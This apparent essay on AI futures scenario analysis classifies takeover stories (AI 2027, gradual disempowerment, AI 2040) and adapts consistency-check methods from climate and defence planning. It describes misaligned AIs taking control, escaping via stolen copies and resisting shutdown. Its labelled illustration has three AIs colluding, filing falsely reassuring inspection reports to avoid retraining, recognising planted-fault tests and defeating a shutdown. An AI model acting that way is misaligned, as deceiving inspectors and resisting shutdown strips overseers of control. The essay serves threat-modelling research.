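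The misalignment question has an unclear answer for Agent-4, the AI that designs Agent-5. Agent-4 doesn't internalize OpenBrain's written specification of how its models should behave, which looks like inner misalignment. But training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow area, can't distinguish honest claims from claims that merely seem honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals that score best under those rewards, which looks like outer misalignment. The answer depends on whether "the goal it was trained toward" means the specification or the rewards, so whoever builds the matrix has to define that phrase.

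Neither answer fits Agent-5. Agent-4 builds it to make the world safe for Agent-4, and it does so, which makes it perfectly aligned with its maker, another AI. Clarke and Martin's question assumes that people choose the training goal, as they do in the earlier stories. The matrix now needs a question such as "Who chose the goal of the AI that takes over?", with "people", "another AI" and "nobody" as the possible answers.

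The slowdown ending doesn't fit in the table because most people lose control to other people rather than to an AI. OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model whose reasoning people can follow, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee uses its power fairly well, though nothing forces it to. Rodriguez and Cox describe this ending as an irreversible concentration of power and the other ending as human extinction.

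#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a jump in capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well now partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US GDP, and payments for labour around 60 percent. A government that depends on taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them.

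If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this reason weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to those that don't. Wages fall as a share of income, so people have less to spend and can no longer strike effectively. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. These pressures reinforce one another, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still.

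The speed and number questions are easy to answer here, since there is no sudden jump and there are many systems. The story would share a cell with part 1 of *What failure looks like*, which also has strong competition, no clear turning point and people who may survive. In Christiano's story, though, each AI pursues a badly chosen target. In Kulveit and colleagues' story, the economy, the culture or the state becomes misaligned, and people would lose their influence even if each AI did exactly what its developer wanted. This is why they say that aligning individual AIs isn't enough.

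Adding the answer "neither" would give the story a place on the misalignment axis, but it would also admit every story in which nothing goes wrong. A better addition is the question "Would people still lose control if every AI did what its developer or owner intended?" The answer is no for the seven stories from 2021 and yes for gradual disempowerment. It is also yes for most people in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The question matters for policy because if the answer is yes, better training methods alone can't solve the problem.

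Gradual disempowerment may not even be a takeover by Clarke and Martin's definition. AIs make most of the important decisions, but their goals may be ordinary, such as running a profitable shipping company. The harm comes from the combined effect of pursuing these goals once nobody needs human workers, voters or customers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to gradual scenarios, arguing that a model is unrealistically simple if it ignores how technology becomes embedded in society. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, but they answered that this isn't certain, because the same economic pressures would also affect governments and culture. The builder of a matrix could add this disagreement as a question: "Can institutions adapt fast enough to keep people's influence as AI takes over their work?" The builder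 could then look for stories where the answer is yes, in which AI does most of the work but voters and unions find new ways of being heard.

Gradual stories can also differ on whether they include a point of no return. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites Krook's version, in which human autonomy declines slowly until it reaches a tipping point, after which AI systems control society. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* has no such point. Clarke and Martin's spare question about irreversibility would distinguish the two.

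#### AI 2040

The newest of the three, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends a future to aim for but does not predict that it will happen. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The story begins on a path much like that of *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the likely result of that path as a poorly controlled intelligence explosion that either ends the world or leads to permanent rule by a technological oligarchy. The world-ending version belongs in the top half of the eight-cell table, but its column is unspecified. The oligarchy belongs outside the table, as does the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

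If governments follow the plan, the US and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, and most other countries join them in a consortium by 2030, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Until 2035, AI is not allowed to exceed the abilities of top human experts, though by then it does about 85 percent of all work and the economy roughly doubles every year. The limit stays in place until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest AIs and to check that they have succeeded. Governments allow superintelligence only after that.

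The speed question has an answer for *AI 2040*, since capability doesn't jump during the 2030s, but that answer doesn't show that people chose the speed. In the seven older stories, speed is a fact about the technology that people have to cope with. The new question would be "Does anyone deliberately limit how capable AI becomes?"

The questions about number and misalignment don't apply, because no AI takes over. From 2040 on, people hand control of infrastructure and armed forces to AIs, but only to AIs that have proved safe. This isn't a takeover by Clarke and Martin's definition, because the AIs have goals that people want. In gradual disempowerment, AIs with harmless goals could also make the decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues regard that as an existential catastrophe. The two stories differ in whether people chose the arrangement together and checked it first, or slid into it because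 everyone who resisted fell behind.

#### A tree above the table

With Bostrom's three speeds and four more yes-or-no questions, the grid would have 192 cells, many of them meaningless, so a short tree works better here. Its first question could be "Who makes the most consequential decisions once AI has surpassed people?"

- People in general do, directly or through AIs they have checked. *AI 2040* with its plan belongs here.
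- A small group does, with the help of obedient AIs. This is the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and the oligarchy that *AI 2040* warns about.
- AIs with goals that people would reject do. The seven stories from 2021 and the race ending of *AI 2027* belong here, and the questions about speed, number and misalignment apply.
- Nobody decides as such. AIs serve companies and states that no longer need people, as in gradual disempowerment.

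The eight cells form a small grid at the end of the third branch. The question about limits on capability applies to every branch, and to the older stories as well. In Flash economy, any state that tries to slow down falls behind economically within two years. In the other gradual and sudden stories, either nobody tries to limit capability or the attempts fail, so the 2021 collection contains no example of a limit that held.

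## Telling impossible combinations from neglected ones

A cell like the empty one in the takeover table can be empty for six reasons, and only neglect calls for a new scenario.

| Why a cell is empty | Example | What the builder does |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One AI controls everything while several rival AIs share power | Strikes it out for good |
| Conflict with known facts | AIs from Earth settle the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, before 2100 | Strikes it out and notes the fact |
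| The question does not arise | Nobody ever builds advanced AI, and its makers keep it secret | Marks it "does not arise" |
| The scenario is filed under another name | Two misaligned superintelligent AIs coexist, as they do for a while in *AI 2027*, but the story is listed by its ending, with one AI | Lists the story in both places |
| No interest | AI stops improving in 2027, and every country then signs a treaty to restrict it | Leaves it empty |
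| Neglect | An AI that is brilliant at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else takes over | Considers writing it |

Misfiled stories are worth looking for first, because finding them only requires rereading the collection. Neglected combinations are hardest to tell from uninteresting ones, because the difference depends on who is using the matrix. The Centre for Future Generations had no use for a future with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, but an official deciding whether to ban such models would probably call that cell neglected.

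Sorting scenarios sometimes reveals neglected ones. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted catastrophes by whether they happen before an AI starts improving itself, during its takeoff or after it has taken over. They ended up with several dozen scenarios, and the sorting helped them identify several new risks.

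### Mendeleev's gaps

The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements. In 1871 he predicted that the element missing below silicon would have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Germanium, discovered in 1886, has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. Mendeleev also predicted a density of 5.9 for gallium. When its discoverer measured 4.7, Mendeleev told him to purify his sample, and the second measurement gave 5.9.

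Mendeleev could predict missing elements because the properties of elements recur at regular intervals, so the neighbours of a gap in his table indicated what belonged there. No such pattern connects the cells of a scenario matrix, so a gap there is only a reason to investigate. The stories next to the empty takeover cell may provide material for a new one, but they aren't evidence that it will ever happen.

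Even Mendeleev's table had no gap for argon, discovered in 1894, because it lacked the whole column of gases that barely react. If the builder of a scenario matrix leaves out a question, the matrix likewise can't show gaps that depend on the answer.

### The consistency check

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains how to remove impossible combinations without reading every cell. A group of experts works through the pairs of answers with an outside facilitator who has no stake in the result:

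1. Pick two axes and ask whether one directly limits the other. If not, leave their pairs blank.
2. If so, take each pair of answers in turn and ask whether both could hold in the same scenario.
3. Mark the pair with a dash if it fits well, a K if it is possible but doubtful, or an X if it is impossible.
4. Write down the reason immediately, because people soon forget it.
5. Once all the pairs are done, remove every cell that contains an X.

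Ritchey's main example is a matrix for the Swedish rescue services, who wanted to know how well prepared they were for accidents with hazardous materials. It has five axes and 768 combinations. A full preparedness plan goes well with broad joint training, so that pair gets a dash, but a full plan with only basic education gets an X.

The word "directly" in the first step matters because an indirect conflict should not get its own X. Suppose a sudden jump in AI leaves no time for minor accidents that would serve as warnings, and governments rarely sign a treaty without warnings. Speed then affects the treaty only through the warnings. If the group also puts an X between "sudden jump" and "treaty", it counts the same obstacle twice and rules out the scenario in which governments sign early for some other reason. Ritchey finds that beginners often make this mistake because they look for incompatibilities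 between every pair of axes.

The group may also find that an answer on one axis is incompatible with every answer on another. Ritchey's software then requires an extra answer on the second axis, such as "not relevant", which is equivalent to "does not arise" in a scenario matrix. Without it, the check would remove every scenario containing the first answer, including good ones.

The check also tests the axes. The first attempt usually shows that some answers are too vague to compare, which is why Ritchey calls the procedure a "garbage detector". The group can merge two neighbouring answers if they get the same marks as each other everywhere, and should split any answer so broad that its marks depend on which version people have in mind.

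#### Three kinds of constraint

An X can mean three things. One is a formal constraint, a contradiction in terms that you can recognize without knowing the subject. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, the answer "only largest cities" on one axis contradicted equal shelter quality for everyone in the country on another.

An empirical constraint depends on what people know about the world. A study at a disaster research centre in Kobe, Japan, paired types of hazard with ways of reducing the risk, and ruled out preventing earthquakes. Ritchey adds that preventing them is impossible only for now.

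A normative constraint excludes what people think they shouldn't do. The Swedish fire chiefs could have given specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it, but thought this was bad policy. Some normative constraints are ethical. A ministry of education in Asia, for example, had to consider whether schools may assess pupils' moral values, and for what purposes.

Normative constraints are useful when a group is choosing a policy, but they don't belong in a matrix of what could happen. Most people would find it unacceptable to let an AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to keep that scenario in the matrix. Formal and empirical constraints do belong there, though empirical ones should be dated because the facts may change.

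### Counting the pairs

If the axes have *v*₁, *v*₂, … *v*ₙ answers, the number of answer pairs is the sum of *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ over every two axes *i* and *j*. Five axes with four answers each can be paired in ten ways, and each pair of axes has 4 × 4 = 16 answer pairs, so a matrix of 1,024 cells has 160 answer pairs.

One forbidden pair fixes the answers on two axes and leaves the other three free, so it removes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. Two forbidden pairs remove at most 128 cells, but only 124 if they involve four different axes, because four cells then contain both pairs.

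| Matrix | Pairs to check | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 axes with 2 answers each | 12 | 8 |
| 5 axes with 2 answers each | 40 | 32 |
| 6 axes with 2 answers each | 60 | 64 |
| 9 axes with 2 answers each | 144 | 512 |
| 5 axes with 4 answers each | 160 | 1,024 |
| 9 axes with 4 answers each | 576 | 262,144 |

At ten minutes each, checking the 160 pairs would take about 27 hours, while reading all 1,024 cells would take about 171. The check saves no time on a small matrix of yes-or-no questions such as the takeover table, which has more pairs than cells. Its builder might as well consider each cell directly.

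### When three answers clash

Checking pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three answers. Consider a future described by these three:

- AI does all paid work.
- Wages are people's only source of income.
- Everyone has enough to live on.

Any two of these assumptions can be true together. If AI does all paid work and everyone has enough to live on, people might receive a share of the profits. If wages are the only income and everyone has enough, people must still have jobs. If AI does all paid work and wages are the only income, people have no income, which is terrible but not contradictory. All three can't be true, because people with no income wouldn't have enough to live on.

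Five axes with four answers each have 640 such triples, four times the number of pairs. It is usually easier to check the pairs, remove the impossible cells and then read each remaining cell as a whole. A reader who tries to tell a cell's story in three or four sentences will often notice the clash.

### The next thousand years in three scenarios

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used the check to imagine what human technology might look like from another star in a thousand years. Astronomers searching for alien technology have often assumed that civilisations keep growing, and the three researchers wanted a wider range of possibilities. Their first matrix had three axes:

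| Economy | Politics | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rule by one | Hierarchical |
| Non-scarcity | Rule by few | Distributed |
| | Rule by all | |
| | Rule by none | |

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations and 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 pairs. The researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for arguments for and against each pair. They then made the judgements themselves, because Claude had made some mistakes. They scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejected anything below 2. That removed eight of the 20 pairs, including rule by one in a distributed society, and left three scenarios:

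- Scarcity, rule by one and a hierarchical society.
- Scarcity, rule by few and a hierarchical society, which is closest to today's world.
- Non-scarcity, rule by all and a distributed society.

The result may be too neat. A score of 1 means low consistency, so the cut-off can reject pairs that are only doubtful. Every combination with rule by none, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues define as the absence or breakdown of organised global politics, also disappeared. Yet for most of recorded history there was no global politics, most goods were scarce and many societies were hierarchical. That combination lasted for thousands of years, so it can't be contradictory. There may be good reasons to doubt that it would return and last in a more connected world, but they would make it unlikely rather than impossible.

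The second matrix described technology, with five axes, 360 combinations and 113 pairs. The researchers kept only pairs with the top score, removing 50 pairs and leaving 11 combinations, or 3 percent. They noted that a smaller set would make the later analysis easier. That is a fair reason for a shortlist, but a search for neglected scenarios should distinguish combinations removed to save work from impossible ones.

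Ritchey says that 1 to 10 percent of combinations survive in most matrices, but that a matrix about the distant future often keeps far more, because developments that far ahead are hard to rule out with any confidence. By that standard, a matrix covering a thousand years should have lost few combinations.

Seeve (2018), in *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios*, objects that a scenario can be discarded for one weak pair even when nearly all its other pairs fit together very well. This is a good objection to a strict cut-off, but not to striking out real contradictions. A scenario with five axes contains ten pairs, and if one is a contradiction, the scenario is impossible however well the other nine fit. Seeve proposes ranking scenarios by the combined scores of all their pairs. The builder can do both by marking only impossible pairs with an X and ranking the remaining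 scenarios by score.

### Testing the empty takeover cell

The empty cell in the takeover table combines a sudden jump, many AI systems and inner misalignment. Each pair of these answers already appears in a published story.

| Pair of answers | Story that contains it |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump, many systems | Flash economy |
| Sudden jump, inner misalignment | Brain-in-a-box, second version |
| Many systems, inner misalignment | What failure looks like, part 2 |

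So no pair is contradictory, unless one of these three stories has a hidden flaw. The three answers could still contradict each other when combined, as in the example about wages, but it is hard to see how. Inner misalignment arises in training, and laboratories often train their systems in similar ways. If one laboratory's AI acquires a goal that nobody intended, its rivals' AIs may well acquire unintended goals too. A sudden jump wouldn't prevent this, and would give everyone less time to notice.

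The best argument against the cell is that a sudden jump makes many rivals less likely. The outcome depends on whether the jump takes longer than the leading laboratory's head start over the next one. Suppose that head start is two months. If the leader's AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, it could disable every competitor before any gets started. If the jump takes six months, the second laboratory's AI begins its own rise when the first is only a third of the way through.

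That gap could also be very small. Laboratories read the same research, hire each other's staff and sometimes lose their models to thieves. In *AI 2027*, China stays in the race by stealing one of OpenBrain's models. A laboratory could even create its own rivals by training several versions of an AI that turn out to have different goals.

The argument therefore makes the cell unlikely if "sudden" means days, but much less so if it means months. Clarke and Martin's wording allows both. Either way, the argument can't explain why this particular cell is empty, because it applies just as well to Flash economy, a story Andrew Critch has written.

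*AI 2027* comes close to filling the cell, but it isn't clear that its two rival AIs are inner misaligned, so the cell still lacks a story written for it. The combination is consistent and could be catastrophic, so "neglected" describes it better than "impossible". A government that prepared only for a single runaway AI would not be ready for this scenario.

### Answers that push on one another

The argument about rivals is hard to capture in a consistency check, because a sudden jump makes "many systems" less likely without ruling it out. Ritchey's check records whether two answers can coexist, but not whether one causes or hinders the other. Cross-impact balances, a method the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, records these influences.

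Experts score how strongly each answer promotes or hinders each answer on the other axes, usually from −3 to +3. They score each direction separately, because the effect of speed on the number of AIs can differ from the effect of the number of AIs on speed. To test a scenario, the builder adds up the scores that each possible answer receives from the scenario's answers on the other axes. The scenario passes if, on every axis, its own answer has the highest total or ties for it.

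Here is the sum for one axis, the number of AIs, with invented scores. The scenario has a sudden jump, open research and many AIs.

| | Push towards one AI | Push towards many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | +2 | −2 |
| Open research | −3 | +3 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **+1** |

"Many" has the higher total, so the scenario passes on this axis. If the research is secret instead, and secrecy scores +2 for one AI and −2 for many, the totals become +4 and −4. A scenario with a sudden jump, secret research and many AIs would then fail, although none of its pairs is impossible. Because the method adds the scores, it can find some three-way conflicts that a check of pairs would miss.

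A scenario that fails this test is unstable, but it could still happen. The two AIs in *AI 2027* coexist for only about a year, but that would be long enough for people to lose control. A builder who kept only stable scenarios might therefore discard the part of the story that matters most. Also, the scores are opinions, and changing one or two of them can change the result.

### The climate matrix

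Climate researchers have used a much larger scenario matrix, and they used computer models for part of the checking. The columns are five stories about society, called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs): sustainability (SSP1), middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). The rows are levels of radiative forcing in 2100, a measure in watts per square metre of how strongly human activity is warming the planet. With seven levels from 1.9 to 8.5, the matrix has 35 cells. SSP2-4.5, for example, is a middle-of-the-road society with a forcing of 4.5.

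The columns leave out climate policy so that researchers can add it and use models of the economy, energy and land use to see what each society would have to do to reach a given row. Several models reached 8.5 only from SSP5, and could not get SSP3 (regional rivalry) down to 2.6 or 1.9. That puts six cells out of reach, four in the top row and two in the SSP3 column. Riahi et al. (2017) report that many models could not reach 2.6, the level consistent with limiting warming to 2°C, from the pathways in which cutting emissions is hardest.

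In most of the models, "out of reach" means only that the software found no solution under its assumptions about technology and policy. In one model, the target counts as infeasible if none of 64 emission profiles meets it. Such findings are useful evidence, but they might prove wrong if a country built nuclear power stations faster than the model allows.

Other cells were possible but hardly used. Of 715 studies from 2014 to 2019 that combined a society with a level of warming, 30 percent used the middle-of-the-road pathway and 29 percent used the highest forcing level. Some cells had no studies. Many studies also used combinations that had proved infeasible in the models. This wasn't always a mistake, since some researchers needed only the population figures from a pathway, or wanted to test an extreme. But it means nobody could have identified the impossible cells by looking for the empty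 ones.

#### A row that expired

The matrix has also changed as the world has. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios for the next round of climate models. The draft opened for public discussion in January 2025, and the final version appeared in April 2026. The seven scenarios are named for their emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative.

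They now consider SSP5-8.5 implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly than it assumed. Many of the older low-emission scenarios are outdated too, because emissions in the 2020s have not fallen as those scenarios required. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers' own consortium, IAMC, even the lowest new scenario no longer stays below 1.5°C of warming throughout the century. The highest could still lead to more than 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves very sensitive.

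In the old matrix, models could reach the top row only from fossil-fuelled development. Now that the row is lower, they can also reach it from regional rivalry. Van Vuuren and colleagues chose regional rivalry for the standard version of the new High scenario because a divided world would find it harder to adapt to the warming. High-to-Low uses fossil-fuelled development instead, because a rich society with strong international institutions could more easily change course late in the century.

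Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and accept that the future could fall outside their range. They also judge each scenario as if climate change did no damage to society, so that researchers who add the damage later won't count it twice. This matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest. Anyone building AI scenarios should record the date and the assumptions behind every X. For example, an X based on the cost of computing in 2024 might already be wrong.

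### Strange is not the same as impossible

Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes a check that removed a scenario many planners would want to keep. Norway's defence research institute wanted to cover every kind of external threat to the country. Its matrix had four axes: who acts, with what goal, by what method and with what means. The axes had 4, 4, 8 and 6 values, which gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values to check. Twelve combinations survived, and the institute grouped them into six classes, from strategic attack to crime.

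One of the pairs the institute struck out was a state taking military control of all of Norway. Johansen concedes that this is generally possible, and Germany did it in 1940. The institute ruled it out because Russia was the only candidate and, in its judgement, lacked the forces to do it in the foreseeable future. This also eliminated every scenario aimed at regime change, because the institute assumed that regime change required control of the whole country.

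Even if the judgement about Russia's forces was right, an attacker can try something it is too weak to achieve. In February 2022, Russia sent troops towards Kyiv to topple Ukraine's government. They failed to take the city, but Ukraine still had to fight the war. Ruling out this pair also seems inconsistent with Johansen's argument that defence planners must consider rare and extreme events, since wars are both. Johansen does recommend testing how the results change if some judgements are different, and this pair would be a good place to start. Marking it K would have kept the scenario in the matrix with a note that it was doubtful.

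People strike out other cells because the combinations sound silly. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a grid of pathways to dangerous AI. One axis is whether the AI becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and the other is whether the cause is someone's intention, someone's mistake, the environment or the AI itself. Most of the eight cells are easy to fill, for example with a deliberately built weapon or a programming error. The two environment cells are harder, and someone building a matrix in a hurry would probably cross them out.

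Yampolskiy filled both cells. Before deployment, people might receive a signal from an alien civilisation that turns out to contain an AI, and run the AI. After deployment, a cosmic ray might hit a chip and flip a single bit in a previously safe system.

The alien signal is very unlikely, though nothing known rules it out. The flipped bit has a likely precedent. In Belgium's 2003 election, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That number is 2 to the power of 12, an error a single flipped bit would produce, and investigators found no better explanation. Such errors are easy to detect, since computers can store extra bits that reveal when one has changed. Someone who had struck out the cell as ridiculous would have had no reason to ask whether the computers running an advanced AI use this safeguard.

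## Turning an empty cell into a scenario

Once a cell has passed the consistency check, somebody still has to write its story. "Sudden jump, many systems, inner misalignment" is only a row of answers, and it doesn't tell a government what would happen or what to watch for. Five steps lead from the row to a story:

1. State the cell's answers, defined precisely enough that someone else could check them.
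2. Ask what would have to be true for all of them to hold at once.
3. Write the causal steps that lead from the present to the ending.
4. Name early signs that people could notice while they can still act.
5. Check the finished story against the cell, ideally by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the answers and asking where it belongs.

The second step shows how much readers have to accept to believe the story. Sammy Martin suggests counting the decisions people would have to get wrong. A story that needs a regulator, a company and two governments to blunder in turn is less plausible than one that ends the same way whatever they choose.

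For the third step, *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives rules strict enough for a computer to apply. Each action must further the actor's aims, respond to another actor's move, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. Every action after the first must follow from, respond to or reverse an earlier one. Every accident must lead to a later action by an actor, so the story can't include an earthquake that nobody reacts to.

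Starting from an existing story and changing very little also helps. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027* by giving the leading company strong rivals and having its misaligned AI resist shutdown. The project kept the 2027 date because changing too many things at once would make the analysis less clear. But it also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI's powers of persuasion more important, so readers can't attribute every difference to the two main changes.

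### Four characteristics and four new stories

The clearest published case of someone making new takeover stories by varying assumptions dates from 2021. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), the comparison of seven stories, came out on 8 September. By the time *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (SammyDMartin and Clarke, 2021) linked to it on 27 September, Martin had written a follow-up with Clarke's help.

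Martin began with a difference between fast and slow stories. In brain-in-a-box, nobody has time to respond. In the slow stories people have years, so the author has to explain why they keep using AI that is visibly going wrong. This led Martin to four characteristics:

- Crucial decisions: which identifiable human mistakes lead to the takeover?
- Competitive pressures: how strong are the incentives to keep deploying AI despite the danger?
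- Takeover capabilities: what must the AIs be able to do to seize control, and from what starting position?
- "Hackability": how far can short-term fixes, such as better monitoring or adjusted rewards, correct misbehaviour?

The four factors depend on one another. If people decide wisely and feel little pressure to compete, a takeover requires AIs that are more capable or harder to correct.

Martin thought the greatest danger in slow stories lay at intermediate levels of hackability, where fixes work on weaker systems, people gain confidence and hand over more power, and then the fixes stop working. If fixes always work, people repair each fault and no takeover happens. If they never work, accidents come early and often, and people may stop building such systems.

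Placing a story on these scales takes judgement, and Martin's changed between the two posts. In the first, Martin judged that Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" needed somewhat stronger competition than part 1 of *What failure looks like*, to explain why people carry on after more serious accidents. In the follow-up, Martin judged that it needed weaker competition, because people in the story coordinate so many repairs. Both reasons make sense, so a builder should write down the reason along with the score.

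Varying the characteristics produced four new stories.

| Story | Setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a narrow AI | A takeover requires very little capability | One AI, not much more capable than its rivals, has a single trick that defeats everyone |
| Compounding Disasters | Very strong competition, very poor decisions, very low hackability | AI accidents do so much damage that AIs can take over a weakened world |
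| Automated War | Strong military competition, a decision to automate command, low hackability | AIs that defend rival countries misjudge one another and fight |
| Failed Production Web | Very strong economic competition, as in Production Web | Companies' AIs defraud and then attack one another, and the war kills people as a side effect |

Martin named the settings in advance only for the narrow AI scenario and Compounding Disasters. The other two scenarios depend more on whether AIs cooperate or fight, which isn't among the four characteristics. This was one of the extra questions in the first post, and Martin had put it aside for later. Failed Production Web starts from the same conditions as Production Web but ends differently because the AIs don't cooperate.

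The story about a narrow AI fills a gap that the first post pointed out, since the AIs in all seven older stories have general abilities. The narrow AI's one trick might be manipulation, a particular deadly technology or breaking into computers. This scenario doesn't require a company to concentrate a huge research effort and pull far ahead, but society must have a weakness that the trick can exploit.

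Martin found some support for this. Viruses already exploit human bodies, and people are easy to manipulate under certain conditions. Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later. But nobody has ever conquered the whole world, anyone who tries will face opposition from everybody else, and persuasion may have hard limits. The story is only a paragraph long and doesn't specify a trick, so readers can't get early signs from it. Someone continuing it would have to choose a trick, because an AI that breaks into banks leaves different traces from one that wins over voters.

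### Stories that don't match their settings

Compounding Disasters shows why the fifth step matters. An AI adviser misleads a government into adopting terrible policies, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Trust and institutions collapse, and AIs that could never have beaten a healthy society take over what remains.

Martin set hackability very low for this story, meaning that fixes hardly work. But the text also allows that fixes might work easily and that nobody tries them because the damage is so great. In that version the problem lies in people's decisions, so the story belongs in a different cell. The two versions call for different precautions. If fixes would work, a government could save the situation by keeping a repair team ready and protecting it from the chaos. If they wouldn't, the team would waste weeks, and switching the systems off would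 be the better plan.

The story also has to explain why nobody stops after the first disaster. Martin compared nuclear weapons with fossil fuels as precedents. No country has treated nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons to use in every war where they might help, but people have kept burning fossil fuels even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments discussed it at the highest level in the late 1960s. The climate precedent fits best when the profits come quickly and the harm comes late and falls on others. A weapon that attacks a city does its harm at once, so the nuclear precedent seems closer here, and the story needs another reason why nobody stops, perhaps that each government fears its enemy's weapons more than its own.

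Automated War reveals a problem with the matrix. Countries entrust drones, factories and surveillance to AIs that pursue their operators' goals well. Martin describes these AIs as both inner and outer aligned, but they are bad at modelling one another and at predicting who would win a fight. They start arms races and then wars they had committed to in advance.

The question "outer or inner misalignment?" has no answer for this story, because each AI has roughly the goal its makers intended. Martin's description also isn't entirely consistent, because it adds that the operators can't simply order the AIs to stand down, which means the AIs fail to do what the operators want. The matrix needs another question, such as "Does the danger come from how each AI treats its operators, or from how the AIs treat one another?" A builder who filed the story under inner misalignment anyway might conclude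 that each country should test its own AI more thoroughly. Such tests could easily miss the flaw, since it appears only when the AI meets an opponent, and rival armies don't share their systems for testing.

### Writing up the empty takeover cell

The consistency check did not rule out the empty cell in the takeover table, so it can serve as an example of the whole procedure. The answers first need tighter definitions. Here, "sudden jump" means that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. "Many" means that at least two AIs with different goals exist when people lose control. "Inner misalignment" must apply to each of these AIs.

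For all three to hold, several other things would have to be true:

- The leading laboratory's head start is shorter than the jump.
- Something common to the laboratories' training methods gives their AIs unintended goals, and tests don't reveal them.
- The AIs gain more by dealing with one another than by fighting or exposing one another.
- The AIs can get hold of important infrastructure quickly. After a sudden jump they have few factories or drones of their own, so they have to hack their way in or persuade people to grant them access.

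Here is a story that meets these conditions, as an illustration and not a forecast.

> **The Mutual Inspection (illustration)**
>
> In March, a laboratory finds a training method that makes its AI a far better researcher. The idea leaks, and two rivals copy it within five weeks. By July, all three AIs outperform any human scientist. Their makers rewarded them only for honest, finished research, but during long projects it always helped to have more computers, more data and fewer interruptions. One AI now wants computers for their own sake, another wants data, and the third wants nobody to alter it. Regulators order each AI to inspect the other two, and each discovers the others' goals within hours. If one reports the others, they will retaliate, and the laboratories will retrain all three. So each writes a reassuring report and mentions a few harmless faults to make it convincing. Officials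 believe the reports and let the AIs run power grids, banks and military networks. In October, an engineer notices that the three are secretly reserving computing time for one another. The government orders a shutdown, but the operators' commands no longer work. The AIs divide the world's data centres between them and leave people only what none of the three wants.

The early signs would be several laboratories making the same breakthrough within weeks of each other, AIs finding only trivial faults in one another, and unexplained traffic between supposedly competing companies.

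The story fits its cell because the jump takes four months, three AIs with different goals exist when the shutdown fails, and nobody trained them toward those goals. It also follows the rules about causes and motives, since there would be no rivals without the leak and each false report protects the AI that writes it. The bargain is the weakest point. Each AI has to trust two others it knows are deceptive, and the only reason the story gives for that trust is fear of retaliation.

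### Does the new story add anything?

A story can fit its cell perfectly and still be useless, so three tests help to decide whether to include it in the collection. Its early signs should differ from those of neighbouring scenarios, it should require different responses, and it should not duplicate a scenario somebody has already written.

The nearest neighbours in the takeover table are the two fast stories that each share two of its answers.

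| | The Mutual Inspection | Flash economy | Brain-in-a-box, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early signs** | Several laboratories leap ahead together, and their AIs praise one another | Production explodes, and states that slow down fall behind | One laboratory pulls far ahead, perhaps in secret |
| **Useful responses** | Plant a fault in one AI and see whether the others report it; stop the AIs from communicating | Train AIs toward better goals; keep people in charge of vital industries | Test and contain the AI before release |

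The illustration passes the first two tests. Better training goals might prevent Flash economy but wouldn't help much here. Planting a fault would help only up to a point. If the other AIs missed it, officials would know something was wrong, but clever AIs might recognise the test, report the planted fault and go on hiding the real ones. The capability ratings of Mengesha and colleagues are a more formal way to compare responses.

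The third test is harder to pass. In the AI Futures Project scenario from 2026, the American company OpenBrain is only a month ahead of two rivals. By September 2027 its AI, Agent-4, vastly outperforms top human experts in hacking, biology and many other fields, and has settled on long-term goals that conflict with its makers'. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which joins forces with Deep-1, a Chinese AI that is also misaligned.

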